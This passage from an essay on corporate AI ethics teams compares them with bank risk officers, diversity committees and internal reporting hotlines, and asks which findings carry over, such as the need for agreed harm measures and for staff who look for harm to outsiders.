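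Making someone responsible should work best where the company has an agreed way to measure the harm, such as checking whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A bank can see its losses, and a diversity committee can count managers every year, but an ethics team often has no accepted threshold for an unfair model, let alone for a chatbot that makes users too dependent on it. Without an agreed measure, a manager can always argue that the team has not shown a problem.

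Banks are the most favourable comparison for AI ethics teams because a risk officer warns the bank about losing its own money. An AI product often hurts people outside the company who never sue, so the company's managers have less reason to listen. Diversity staff are closer to ethics teams in this respect, since the people who miss out on promotion are seldom the ones making the decision. Reporting systems fit less well, because 92% of hotline users who stated their connection to the company were employees. A company therefore needs staff who look for harm to outsiders, rather than relying on complaints to reveal it.

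The effect sizes are the part of this evidence least likely to apply to AI ethics teams. For example, the 20% fall in settlements associated with heavy use of internal reporting systems can't be used to predict an ethics team's effect. The finding most likely to apply is that a post or committee can exist without changing anything, because that depends on how managers treat specialists, whatever their field. None of the three main studies tested how many specialists a company needs or whether they should be able to veto decisions.
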